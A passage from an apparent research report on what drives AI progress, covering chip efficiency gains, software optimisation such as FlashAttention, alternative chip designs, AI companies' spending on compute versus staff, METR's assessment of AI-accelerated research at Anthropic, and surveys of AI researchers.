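The second die gives the buyer twice the silicon, so it isn't an efficiency gain. Dally also reports a 1,250-fold improvement in energy efficiency, compared with 5,000-fold in speed, which implies that the newer chip draws about four times as much power.

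This is a manufacturer's account of its own products, and it compares the peak speed of a 2012 chip at 32 bits with that of a 2024 chip at 4 bits. A developer who trains in 8-bit numbers and doesn't use sparsity gets about a quarter of the reported gain. Performance in a fixed number format has grown more slowly still. Pilz and colleagues cite growth of 1.38 times a year in the 16-bit performance of AI chips generally, or a factor of 48 over twelve years.

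Epoch AI thinks AI developers have already captured most of the easy gains from lower precision and that number formats have "little or no room to shrink further". Dally agrees that the easy steps are over but expects formats below four bits. In 2024 he forecast another tenfold gain from sparsity, number formats and moving data less. Only two halvings separate four bits from one, so even if both work, they can't match the three halvings that brought formats down to four bits. Reducing data movement looks more promising. By Dally's estimates, reading a number from a small memory nearby takes about 5 picojoules, reading it from a large memory spread over the chip takes 50, and reading it from memory off the chip takes about ten times as much as that.

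### What denser chips cost to develop

Bloom and colleagues, who found the 18-fold rise in chip research effort, measure research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity in chipmaking by dividing the growth rate of transistor density by the effective number of researchers. It takes density growth as roughly constant at 35% a year, which is Moore's law. It estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the combined research spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. On this measure, productivity fell by nearly 7% a year between 1971 and 2014, halving about every decade.

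The formula counts every added researcher as a full addition to effort. If researchers duplicate one another's work, some of the apparent fall in productivity comes from that duplication. The GATE model uses a value of 0.4 for λ, which means that 18 times as many researchers provide only 18^0.4, or about 3.2, times as much useful effort.

Density is also a narrow measure of output. Company research budgets pay for instructions, number formats and software as well as smaller transistors, so the formula counts the cost of the other work but not its results. Dally's figures imply that single-chip AI performance doubled every year, compared with about every two years for density. Measuring output by performance would make recent research look about twice as productive, but productivity would still have fallen ninefold since 1971. This measure would also credit researchers with gains from formats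 and instructions that they can't repeat.

Developing any leading chip is slow and expensive. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, design alone takes a year or longer. The published summary of Dally's 2026 talk puts the effort behind a new Nvidia chip at 3,000 person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that is $900 million, excluding the cost of a factory.

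Research takes longer than design, and three to five years from paper to product is normal even inside the leading company. Dally and Song Han published their method for removing connections from neural networks in 2015. Dally spent four or five years looking for a way to make it work in hardware, and Nvidia first sold a chip with sparsity support in 2020. The work on scale factors for small groups of numbers appeared in 2021 and reached customers with Blackwell in late 2024. More radical ideas probably take longer.

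Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A 2027 grant for hardware research might therefore influence frontier models from about 2031 until the mid-2030s.

### Designing software and hardware together

Software can also get more speed from existing chips. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer, repeatedly rewriting the program to suit the machine.

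| Version of the program | Running time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7.1 hours | 1 |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11 |
| C | 9 minutes | 47 |
| Work spread over all the cores | 70 seconds | 366 |
| Work divided into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,727 |
| Automatic use of vector instructions | 1.1 seconds | 23,224 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,806 |

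Changing the programming language made the program 47 times faster. Fitting the program to the hardware made it about 1,300 times faster again, and the largest single step was reducing traffic to slow memory. Even the last version reached only about 40% of the computer's peak speed.

AI developers can't expect another factor of 60,000, because their matrix software already uses all these methods, but smaller gains are still worth having. Dally reports that in the six months after the H100's first results on a standard set of AI tests, Nvidia's engineers made it 2.5 to 3 times as fast on those tests without changing the hardware.

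*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to the Transformer. Attention scores every position in a text against every other, so a text of 1,024 tokens needs about a million scores each time. Ordinary software writes these scores to the chip's main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights that add up to one, then writes the weights out and reads them again. FlashAttention splits the text into blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and never stores the full table of scores.

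The difficulty is that each weight depends on a sum over the whole row of scores. FlashAttention solves this by keeping a running maximum m and a running sum s. When it has processed two blocks with maxima m₁ and m₂ and sums s₁ and s₂, it combines them as

m = max(m₁, m₂), s = e^(m₁ − m) · s₁ + e^(m₂ − m) · s₂

and rescales the partial results in the same way. The answer is exactly what ordinary attention would give. During training, FlashAttention recalculates the scores when it needs them again, because that is faster than fetching them.

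| Attention in GPT-2 on an A100 chip | Ordinary | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Memory traffic | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention does 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but runs 5.7 times as fast. The gain for a whole training run is smaller because attention is only part of the computation. In the Chicago experiments described earlier, training time fell by about a third.

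Such software has to change with the hardware. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah et al., 2024) reports that the previous version reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed, and that the rewrite reached up to 75% at 16 bits. By then the H100 had been on sale for well over a year. This work needs a few skilled programmers and some chip time, so a foundation that could never pay to develop a new chip can afford it. The results also reach users within months.

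### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. The losing idea runs slowly, so researchers get poor results from it and stop working on it. Chip makers then see no demand for hardware that would help it.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had the central methods by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors, which did calculations one after another, were poorly suited to them. Demand for video games funded chips that did many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom. They reported that training took five to six days. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) lists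 the card, Nvidia's GTX 580, at $499.

AlexNet was trained on graphics cards that nobody had designed for neural networks. A funder comparing architectures in 1995 would have concluded that neural networks were a poor investment. The field still lacked cheap parallel chips, which were clearly necessary, and the large collection of labelled images that AlexNet learned from, which dates from about 2009.

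Defenders of current hardware reply that chips are now designed to suit the models. Nvidia added matrix instructions after neural networks became popular, then added number formats and support for sparsity to suit them. It also keeps its chips programmable so that they can run new designs, and Dally cites DeepSeek-V3 as a design that a more rigid chip would have handled badly. When a questioner at the 2026 talk asked whether there was a way to break the hardware lottery, Dally answered, "Why would we want to?" This answer carries little weight because Nvidia benefits when researchers design for its chips. The argument that chips adapt to models is stronger, but it applies mainly to designs that still consist of large matrix products. Networks with irregular patterns of zeros remain hard to run fast, which is why Nvidia settled for supporting two zeros in every four values.

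In the controlled experiments described in the previous section, Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM by counting operations rather than measuring running time. The Transformer's advantage therefore can't be due only to its suiting parallel chips. Hardware may still have influenced the result indirectly, because engineers spent years tuning the design that ran fast.

The hardware lottery has probably delayed good ideas, as it did with neural networks, but this doesn't show that there is a much better architecture that lacks only the right chip. A funder can look for one cheaply by counting the operations new designs need as well as timing them. If a design needs fewer operations but runs slowly, the next step is to pay for specialised software like FlashAttention. New hardware makes sense only if that fails. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million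 to $80 million over two to three years, which is far less than a leading Nvidia chip costs to develop but still too much for an untested idea.

### Analog, photonic and neuromorphic chips

Some researchers want to replace digital arithmetic. Analog chips represent numbers as voltages or currents and can multiply a number by a weight where the weight is stored, which avoids moving the weight. Photonic chips do the multiplication with light. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by having their units send signals only when something changes. All three could save a lot of energy, and reports of hundredfold gains are common.

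A new technology that is five times as energy-efficient as commercial chips in the laboratory may have no real advantage, because a conventional digital prototype has achieved a similar lead. Nvidia's researchers built an experimental digital chip, 0.153 square millimetres in size, that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt. The commercial B200 performs about 20 trillion, if it draws around 1,000 watts. The prototype reached its figure at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly, and it didn't need the memory and communication links of a full product.

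*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), by researchers at the company Lightmatter, reports the most complete photonic result, a processor that ran standard image and language networks at close to ordinary accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. The H100, a digital chip from 2022, is more efficient, reaching up to 1.4 trillion at 16 bits according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

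Kalinin and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimate in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* that their design could reach 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, more than a hundred times the efficiency of a current GPU. The machine they built handles a few hundred weights at a time, while language models have billions. The estimate assumes that the machine's parts will scale up without losing accuracy or efficiency.

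Other comparisons cover only one step of a model. Leroux and colleagues (2025) designed an analog circuit for attention and calculated that it could use up to 10,000 times less energy for that step than GPUs do. If attention used a fifth of a model's energy, even a circuit that needed no energy would reduce the total by only 20%.

Abreu and colleagues (2025) ran a small language model, with 370 million parameters, on Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic research chip. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as Transformer models on a small GPU for portable devices, and used half the energy. But their model also replaced the Transformer with a design that avoids matrix multiplication, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chip. Low-power devices might well benefit from this combination. The result provides little evidence about data centres, where large batches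 keep ordinary chips busy.

The equipment around the chip also limits the possible saving in a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and networking, other processors, cooling and losses in power delivery use the rest. If a new chip used no power at all and nothing else changed, total efficiency would rise by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Cooler chips would also reduce the power needed for cooling, so the true limit is somewhat higher, but still far below a factor of 100.

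In 2026, Dally dismissed alternatives to silicon as not yet competitive. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2025 measurements support his view for large models. Commercial experience also supports it. Lightmatter, founded in 2017, had raised about $850 million by late 2024, and its main products use light to connect digital chips instead of replacing them. Digital chips use much of their energy to move data, so optical links may bring benefits sooner than optical arithmetic. A public funder could pay for prototypes of the more radical designs in stages, with each further grant depending on the measured energy use and accuracy of a complete system running a current model.

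## Company data on researchers and computing power

Cheaper chips lower the cost of every experiment, but a laboratory still has to decide how much chip time to buy for each researcher. AI companies stake billions of dollars on this decision, so their financial accounts provide some evidence of how much computing power and labour each contribute to research.

### What developers spend

Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies listed on the stock market in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's projections from December 2025.

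| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and training compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
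| Staff | under $2.9 billion | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |

Anthropic's staff figure is what remains after subtracting two other costs from its total expenses. The company expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. Its gross margin of 40% implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Subtracting that and the $4.1 billion for research and training leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

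MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic each spent more on research and training compute than on any other expense. This compute accounted for 75% of combined spending on staff and research and training compute at MiniMax, 72% at Z.ai and at least 59% at Anthropic. The breakdown does not list hardware research separately or distinguish architectures from other algorithms, so it shows only the split between staff and compute.

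Anthropic has since filed for its own stock-market listing, and the filing suggests that compute's share has grown. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $1.7 billion on personnel (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If serving customers took a third of that compute, research and training compute cost almost four times as much as the company's entire staff.

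### How Anthropic divides its research compute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute, how much of their research is done by AI systems, and how well people oversee AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research used about 12%.

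Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on research and development compute in the first half of the year, or over $170 million a week, so the 12% used by its AI agents is worth at least $20 million a week. A foundation's $10 million budget for algorithm research would not cover four days of that use.

The figures cover a single week and come from the company itself. The independent evaluator METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. The two published shares also don't show how much compute went to architectures, optimizers or data, which a funder comparing these areas would need to know.

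### From spending shares to weights

A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity, the percentage by which research output rises when the input grows by 1%. MiniMax's ratio of compute to researcher spending, about 3 to 1, therefore implies an elasticity of about 0.75 for compute. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic uses a much lower figure, 0.45, from a model by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A funder with $10 million for algorithm research would spend $7.5 million on chip time under the first figure and $4.5 million under the second.

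The higher figure depends on MiniMax having chosen its mix of researchers and chips well. To do that, its managers would need to know roughly what another researcher or another thousand chips would add, and be free to change both. If they did choose well, the last dollar spent on each input brought the same return, so MiniMax can't use the spending shares to decide where its next dollar should go. The shares are more useful to a group with a very different mix, such as a university group with many students and few chips.

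Prices must also stay the same as the company buys more. Suppose hiring one more researcher forces a company to raise everyone's pay. The true cost of that researcher is then more than one salary, and the company will hire only someone who adds correspondingly more. The general relation is

w_K / w_L = (S_K / S_L) · (1 + e_K) / (1 + e_L)

where w is an input's weight and S is the spending on it, for compute (K) and labour (L). The term e is the percentage by which an input's price rises when the company buys 1% more of it. If pay at MiniMax rose by 1% for every 1% increase in staff, while chip prices stayed constant, the compute weight would be 0.60 instead of 0.75. Reaching 0.45 would take a 2.6% rise in pay, which seems steep even for AI researchers.

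Compute prices also vary. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which it told investors currently cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. An extra chip therefore costs Anthropic more than the average chip, so the weight on compute should be higher than compute's share of Anthropic's spending. This widens the gap with Greenblatt's figure.

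Stock-based pay, which made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion personnel bill in the quarter, adds another uncertainty. That expense depends partly on how the company values its shares and when awards vest, as well as on what it must offer to hire someone.

The definition of research compute probably matters more than any of these corrections. MiniMax's $142 million covers both experiments and the training of models it released, while Greenblatt's weight applies to the compute that helps researchers improve software. The next table recalculates MiniMax's weight using two estimates, both from OpenAI, of how much of the total to count. It also shows the weight if only half of the staff cost is for research.

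| Compute counted as research | Weight, all staff | Weight, half of staff |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 90%, leaving out only final training runs | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 25%, following press reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The 90% figure comes from Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's development compute. The 25% figure comes from Whitfill and Wu, who cite a report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research. Using the 25% figure and counting all staff gives a weight close to Greenblatt's. But "training" in that report probably includes many trial runs, which also help researchers.

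Even with perfect accounts, compute's weight is constant only if the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, is 1. Suppose compute starts with a weight of 0.45 and AI tools then make each researcher four times as productive, with research compute unchanged. Compute's weight rises to 0.77 if σ is 0.5, because compute is now the scarce input, but falls to 0.29 if σ is 2.

A weight of 0.6 to 0.75 therefore seems reasonable for the whole process of developing a model at a company in 2025. The accounts are not detailed enough to rule out a weight of 0.45 for the narrower job of finding better algorithms.

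### Estimates from the historical record

Economists have also estimated compute's weight from changes over time, without assuming that companies chose a good mix of researchers and compute. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated it at 29% to 44% using computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021, which is below the compute share at all three companies. This could be because research has come to depend more on compute since 2021, or because language models need more of it than vision models did.

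In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk compared long-run growth rates. AI patents and publications doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. If the number of researchers had stayed constant, these rates would imply a compute weight of 0.2 in a Cobb-Douglas function, and any growth in the number of researchers would lower that weight. However, a count of papers is a poor measure of progress, since a paper on the Transformer counts the same as one on a slightly better activation function.

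Whitfill and Wu estimated σ instead of the weight. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for parts of the period from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations of one company in one year. If each company minimised its costs, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope shows how strongly companies shift toward compute when it becomes cheaper relative to labour. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers substitutes.

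This calculation treats a given amount of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024. But if researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, an experiment becomes more expensive as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

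The factor x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale is as informative as one at full frontier scale, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the inputs cannot replace each other at all.

The same facts can give both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the compute available per researcher grows 380-fold, and the largest training run grows 1,000-fold.

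| | Input is compute | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Change in its price relative to wages | 10 times lower | 100 times higher |
| Change in the amount per researcher | 380 times higher | 2.6 times lower |
| Implied σ | 2.58 | 0.21 |

Spending on compute relative to wages rises 38-fold in both columns. If compute is measured in operations, the company responded to a lower price by buying far more. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, the company kept paying for them even as they became a hundred times more expensive, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

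The controlled experiments on architectures give some support to both versions. Innovations such as mixture-of-experts need large-scale tests, as the second version assumes. But Reflection screens ideas on models much smaller than its final one, so its experiments need not grow as fast as its largest runs. If researchers have become better at learning from small runs, x has risen, and Whitfill and Wu's second version overstates how scarce useful experiments have become.

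The weaknesses in the data matter most for the second version. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on the single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption forces the number of near-frontier experiments to be constant. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

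That shortcut also undermines a test that seems to favour the second version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, yet it did. But they calculate research compute by dividing training compute by three, so the added variable automatically explains much of K/H, and σ could have fallen toward zero even if the first version were correct. For the same reason, the second regression's close fit, which explains 98% of the variation, is not strong evidence for it.

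The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and include sales and operations staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI until 2018, and from job advertisements and salary websites for most other years. The price of compute is a rental rate for the chips each company was probably using. Large developers may have received compute through partnerships with investors, at prices outsiders don't know.

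Allowing for errors in the data, Whitfill and Wu put the standard error at about 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second. Each estimate is therefore probably on the correct side of the dividing line at 1, if the version that produced it is right. But the standard errors don't account for choosing the wrong version, and data from four companies can't show which version is right. Until someone obtains real records of research compute, a funder should not rely on researchers to make up for a shortage of chips, or on chips to make up for a shortage of researchers.

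### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained some of the records that earlier studies had lacked. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic had invited METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

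METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The tests also have few hard questions left, which makes recent progress harder to measure. An acceleration is likely, but a doubling is less certain.

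METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. It thought other causes had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

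Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would have been especially useful for comparing research compute with labour. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

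### How much faster researchers must work

Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled the pace of progress by helping researchers, it must have more than doubled their output. Training compute also contributes to progress, and its growth did not speed up, so software must have improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, or 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If research compute and labour have equal weights, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

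The compute weight greatly affects this calculation. The table gives the speed-up in labour that each weight requires if research compute stays on its earlier path.

| Compute weight | Software progress 2 times as fast | Software progress 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.50 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.75 (MiniMax's spending) | 16 | 81 |

Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find, that would speed up software progress 3.9 times with a compute weight of 0.45, but only 1.9 times with a weight of 0.75.

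Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026) used a more objective measure, the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output rose less than eightfold. Assuming that a line of code was as useful as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

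In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had achieved a fourfold speed-up, defined as AI help worth as much as having employees do everything, from coding to meetings, four times as fast. With a compute weight of 0.45, the doubled pace that METR later found requires a speed-up of roughly 3.5 to 7.4 times. This is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's view unless the tools improved a great deal in the meantime or something besides labour also increased.

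### How much credit research compute deserves

Tadepalli thinks research compute is the missing factor. METR's public statements rule out faster growth in training compute, but leave open whether Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute if they suddenly produce more ideas. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

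Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, sets out the arithmetic. If AI makes each researcher K times as productive and compute has a constant price, the company should also multiply its research compute by K. Software progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of this gain and the extra compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute and the remaining 20% to other causes. If the pace doubles, these shares correspond to factors of about 1.36 from AI, 1.28 from research compute and 1.15 from other causes.

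The weak point, as Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption of a constant price. Anthropic has to rent additional chips or take them from training and customers, starting with the ones most useful to take. If each further chip costs more, the company will increase its research compute by less than K. The next table applies the same formula with rising prices, and its last column keeps METR's 20% for other causes.

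| Price of the last chip after each doubling of research compute | Growth in research compute if researchers become 4 times as productive | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times higher | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times higher | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times higher | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times higher | 1.3 times | 85% | 68% |

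Tadepalli calculates that AI reaches 80% only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. This agrees with the table if the 80% refers to the joint gain from AI and research compute. If researchers and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the price rises fourfold with each doubling, because more productive researchers make chips more valuable to the company.

Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute to its researchers. Tadepalli replies that, for AI's share of the acceleration to be 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, even though leading developers constantly reconsider how to allocate compute. Otherwise, METR's figure requires a labour weight of about 0.9. But all three companies in Epoch AI's breakdown spent more on research and training compute than on staff, which suggests a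 lower weight. With MiniMax's compute weight of 0.75 and constant prices, AI's share of the acceleration would fall to 20% and research compute's would rise to 60%.

These shares all describe what a rational company would have done. Anthropic's accounts can be used to check roughly what it did. Tadepalli argues that doubling the pace of progress requires research compute to rise about 1.7 times above its earlier trend, because maintaining the old pace already required compute to grow at the old rate. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. By 2025 it was spending $6.8 billion, an increase of about four times a year. Another 13 months or so of that growth would have brought annualized spending to $30 billion to $32 billion by the third quarter of 2026. The actual figure was almost $40 billion.

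Total compute spending was therefore 20% to 30% above its trend. The share for research and training also seems to have grown, from 60% in 2025 to perhaps two-thirds in 2026, which would put research and training compute 35% to 50% above trend. This is less than Tadepalli's argument requires, and some of the extra money went to higher short-term prices rather than more chips. But newer chips do more work per dollar, and the company could have moved compute from final training runs to experiments without changing either total. A better test would count chips in use, which Epoch AI now estimates for five leading developers, but outsiders would still need to know how many of those chips ran experiments.

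Research compute probably accounts for some of what METR attributed to AI, though the evidence for 36% is mostly theoretical. Tadepalli also suggests that METR may have counted the extra compute as an effect of AI, because buying it only made sense once AI had made researchers more productive. In that case, METR's 80% would be correct.

That way of counting is reasonable for measuring AI's total effect on a company that can buy more chips, but it would mislead a funder supporting university groups that can't. If AI tools made such a group four times as productive and its chip time stayed the same, its research would go 2.1 times as fast with Greenblatt's weights and only 1.4 times as fast with MiniMax's. If its chip time also quadrupled, its research would go four times as fast with either set of weights.

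## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can collect thousands of researchers' views on what would have happened with fewer researchers or more expensive chips. Company accounts can't show this, and they cover only a few developers. But survey answers are opinions, and they depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

### Imagining less of each input

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The newest published answers about the causes of progress appear to be from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers responded, 15% of those contacted. In October 2025, AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in its *FAQ*.

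Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if there had been half as much of each of five inputs. They estimated that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that less researcher effort and less progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

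Grace and colleagues think the fairly even answers count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. But respondents who saw the inputs as complements would also give fairly even answers. Answers of 0% and 100% were also more common than expected, which suggests that some respondents misunderstood the question.

Exact medians are available for the previous wave, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%.

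| Imagined change over the past decade or so | Example answers in the question | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 50%, 20% | 25% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 75%, 20% | 60% |
| Half the work on training data | 20% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 20% | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 20% | 50% |

Algorithms tied for second place in 2022 but were near the bottom in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and may have changed researchers' minds. The difference could also be noise, since AI Impacts sends most questions to a random subset of respondents, and each 2022 median is probably based on a few hundred answers at most.

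### Why the answers are not a ranking

Funding and researcher effort are inputs, which a funder can change directly. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware are outcomes of research. The data question mixes the two, because it describes half the effort as possibly meaning half as many datasets.

Halving an outcome is a much bigger change than halving the effort behind it. With GATE's exponent of 0.4 for research effort, halving a year's effort reduces that year's algorithmic progress by 24%, while halving the progress would require removing 82% of the effort. Someone who believed this, and who thought capabilities advance in proportion to algorithms, would answer about 24% to the question on researchers and 50% to the question on algorithms. Those answers are close to the 2022 medians, so the two medians may reflect the same belief about how much research matters. (Over a full decade the loss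 from halving effort would be somewhat smaller, because a slower field uses up fewer of its easy ideas.)

The hypothetical changes also differ in size. In the hardware question, computing ends the period four times as expensive as it really was, while funding and researcher effort are only halved. If progress is proportional to some power of the computing that a dollar buys, and quadrupling the cost loses 60% of progress, then doubling it would lose 37%, almost the same as the 35% for halving funding.

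AI Impacts told respondents that "progress in AI capabilities" was an imprecise concept and that they should use their own understanding of it. The hardware answer depends heavily on how they measured progress. On a logarithmic scale, a 5-fold fall in cost is 54% of a 20-fold fall, so a respondent who measured progress that way could answer at most 46%, even if cheaper hardware had caused all the progress. The median respondent answered 60%, and so must have used another measure or been influenced by the example.

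The examples could well have influenced the answers. AI Impacts gave 75% and 20% as example answers to the hardware question, but only 20% for data, funding and algorithms. Wording has affected answers elsewhere in this survey series. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the chance of this happening within certain numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years.

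The five losses add up to 220%, partly because the categories overlap. Funding pays for researchers, data and chips, so halving it also cuts those. The inputs also work together. The median losses for hardware, data and algorithms are 60%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 160%. But if progress is the product of these three inputs, making all three cuts at once leaves 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, of the progress, a loss of 90%. The sum is larger because it counts progress that needed all three inputs more than once. A funder therefore can't turn the medians into budget shares by dividing each by the total.

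The answer about funding is useful because funders control how much they spend. A median loss of 35% means that half the money would have produced 65% of the progress, which fits the usual assumption of diminishing returns. It doesn't show where the other half did the most good.

### What researchers would do with a bigger budget

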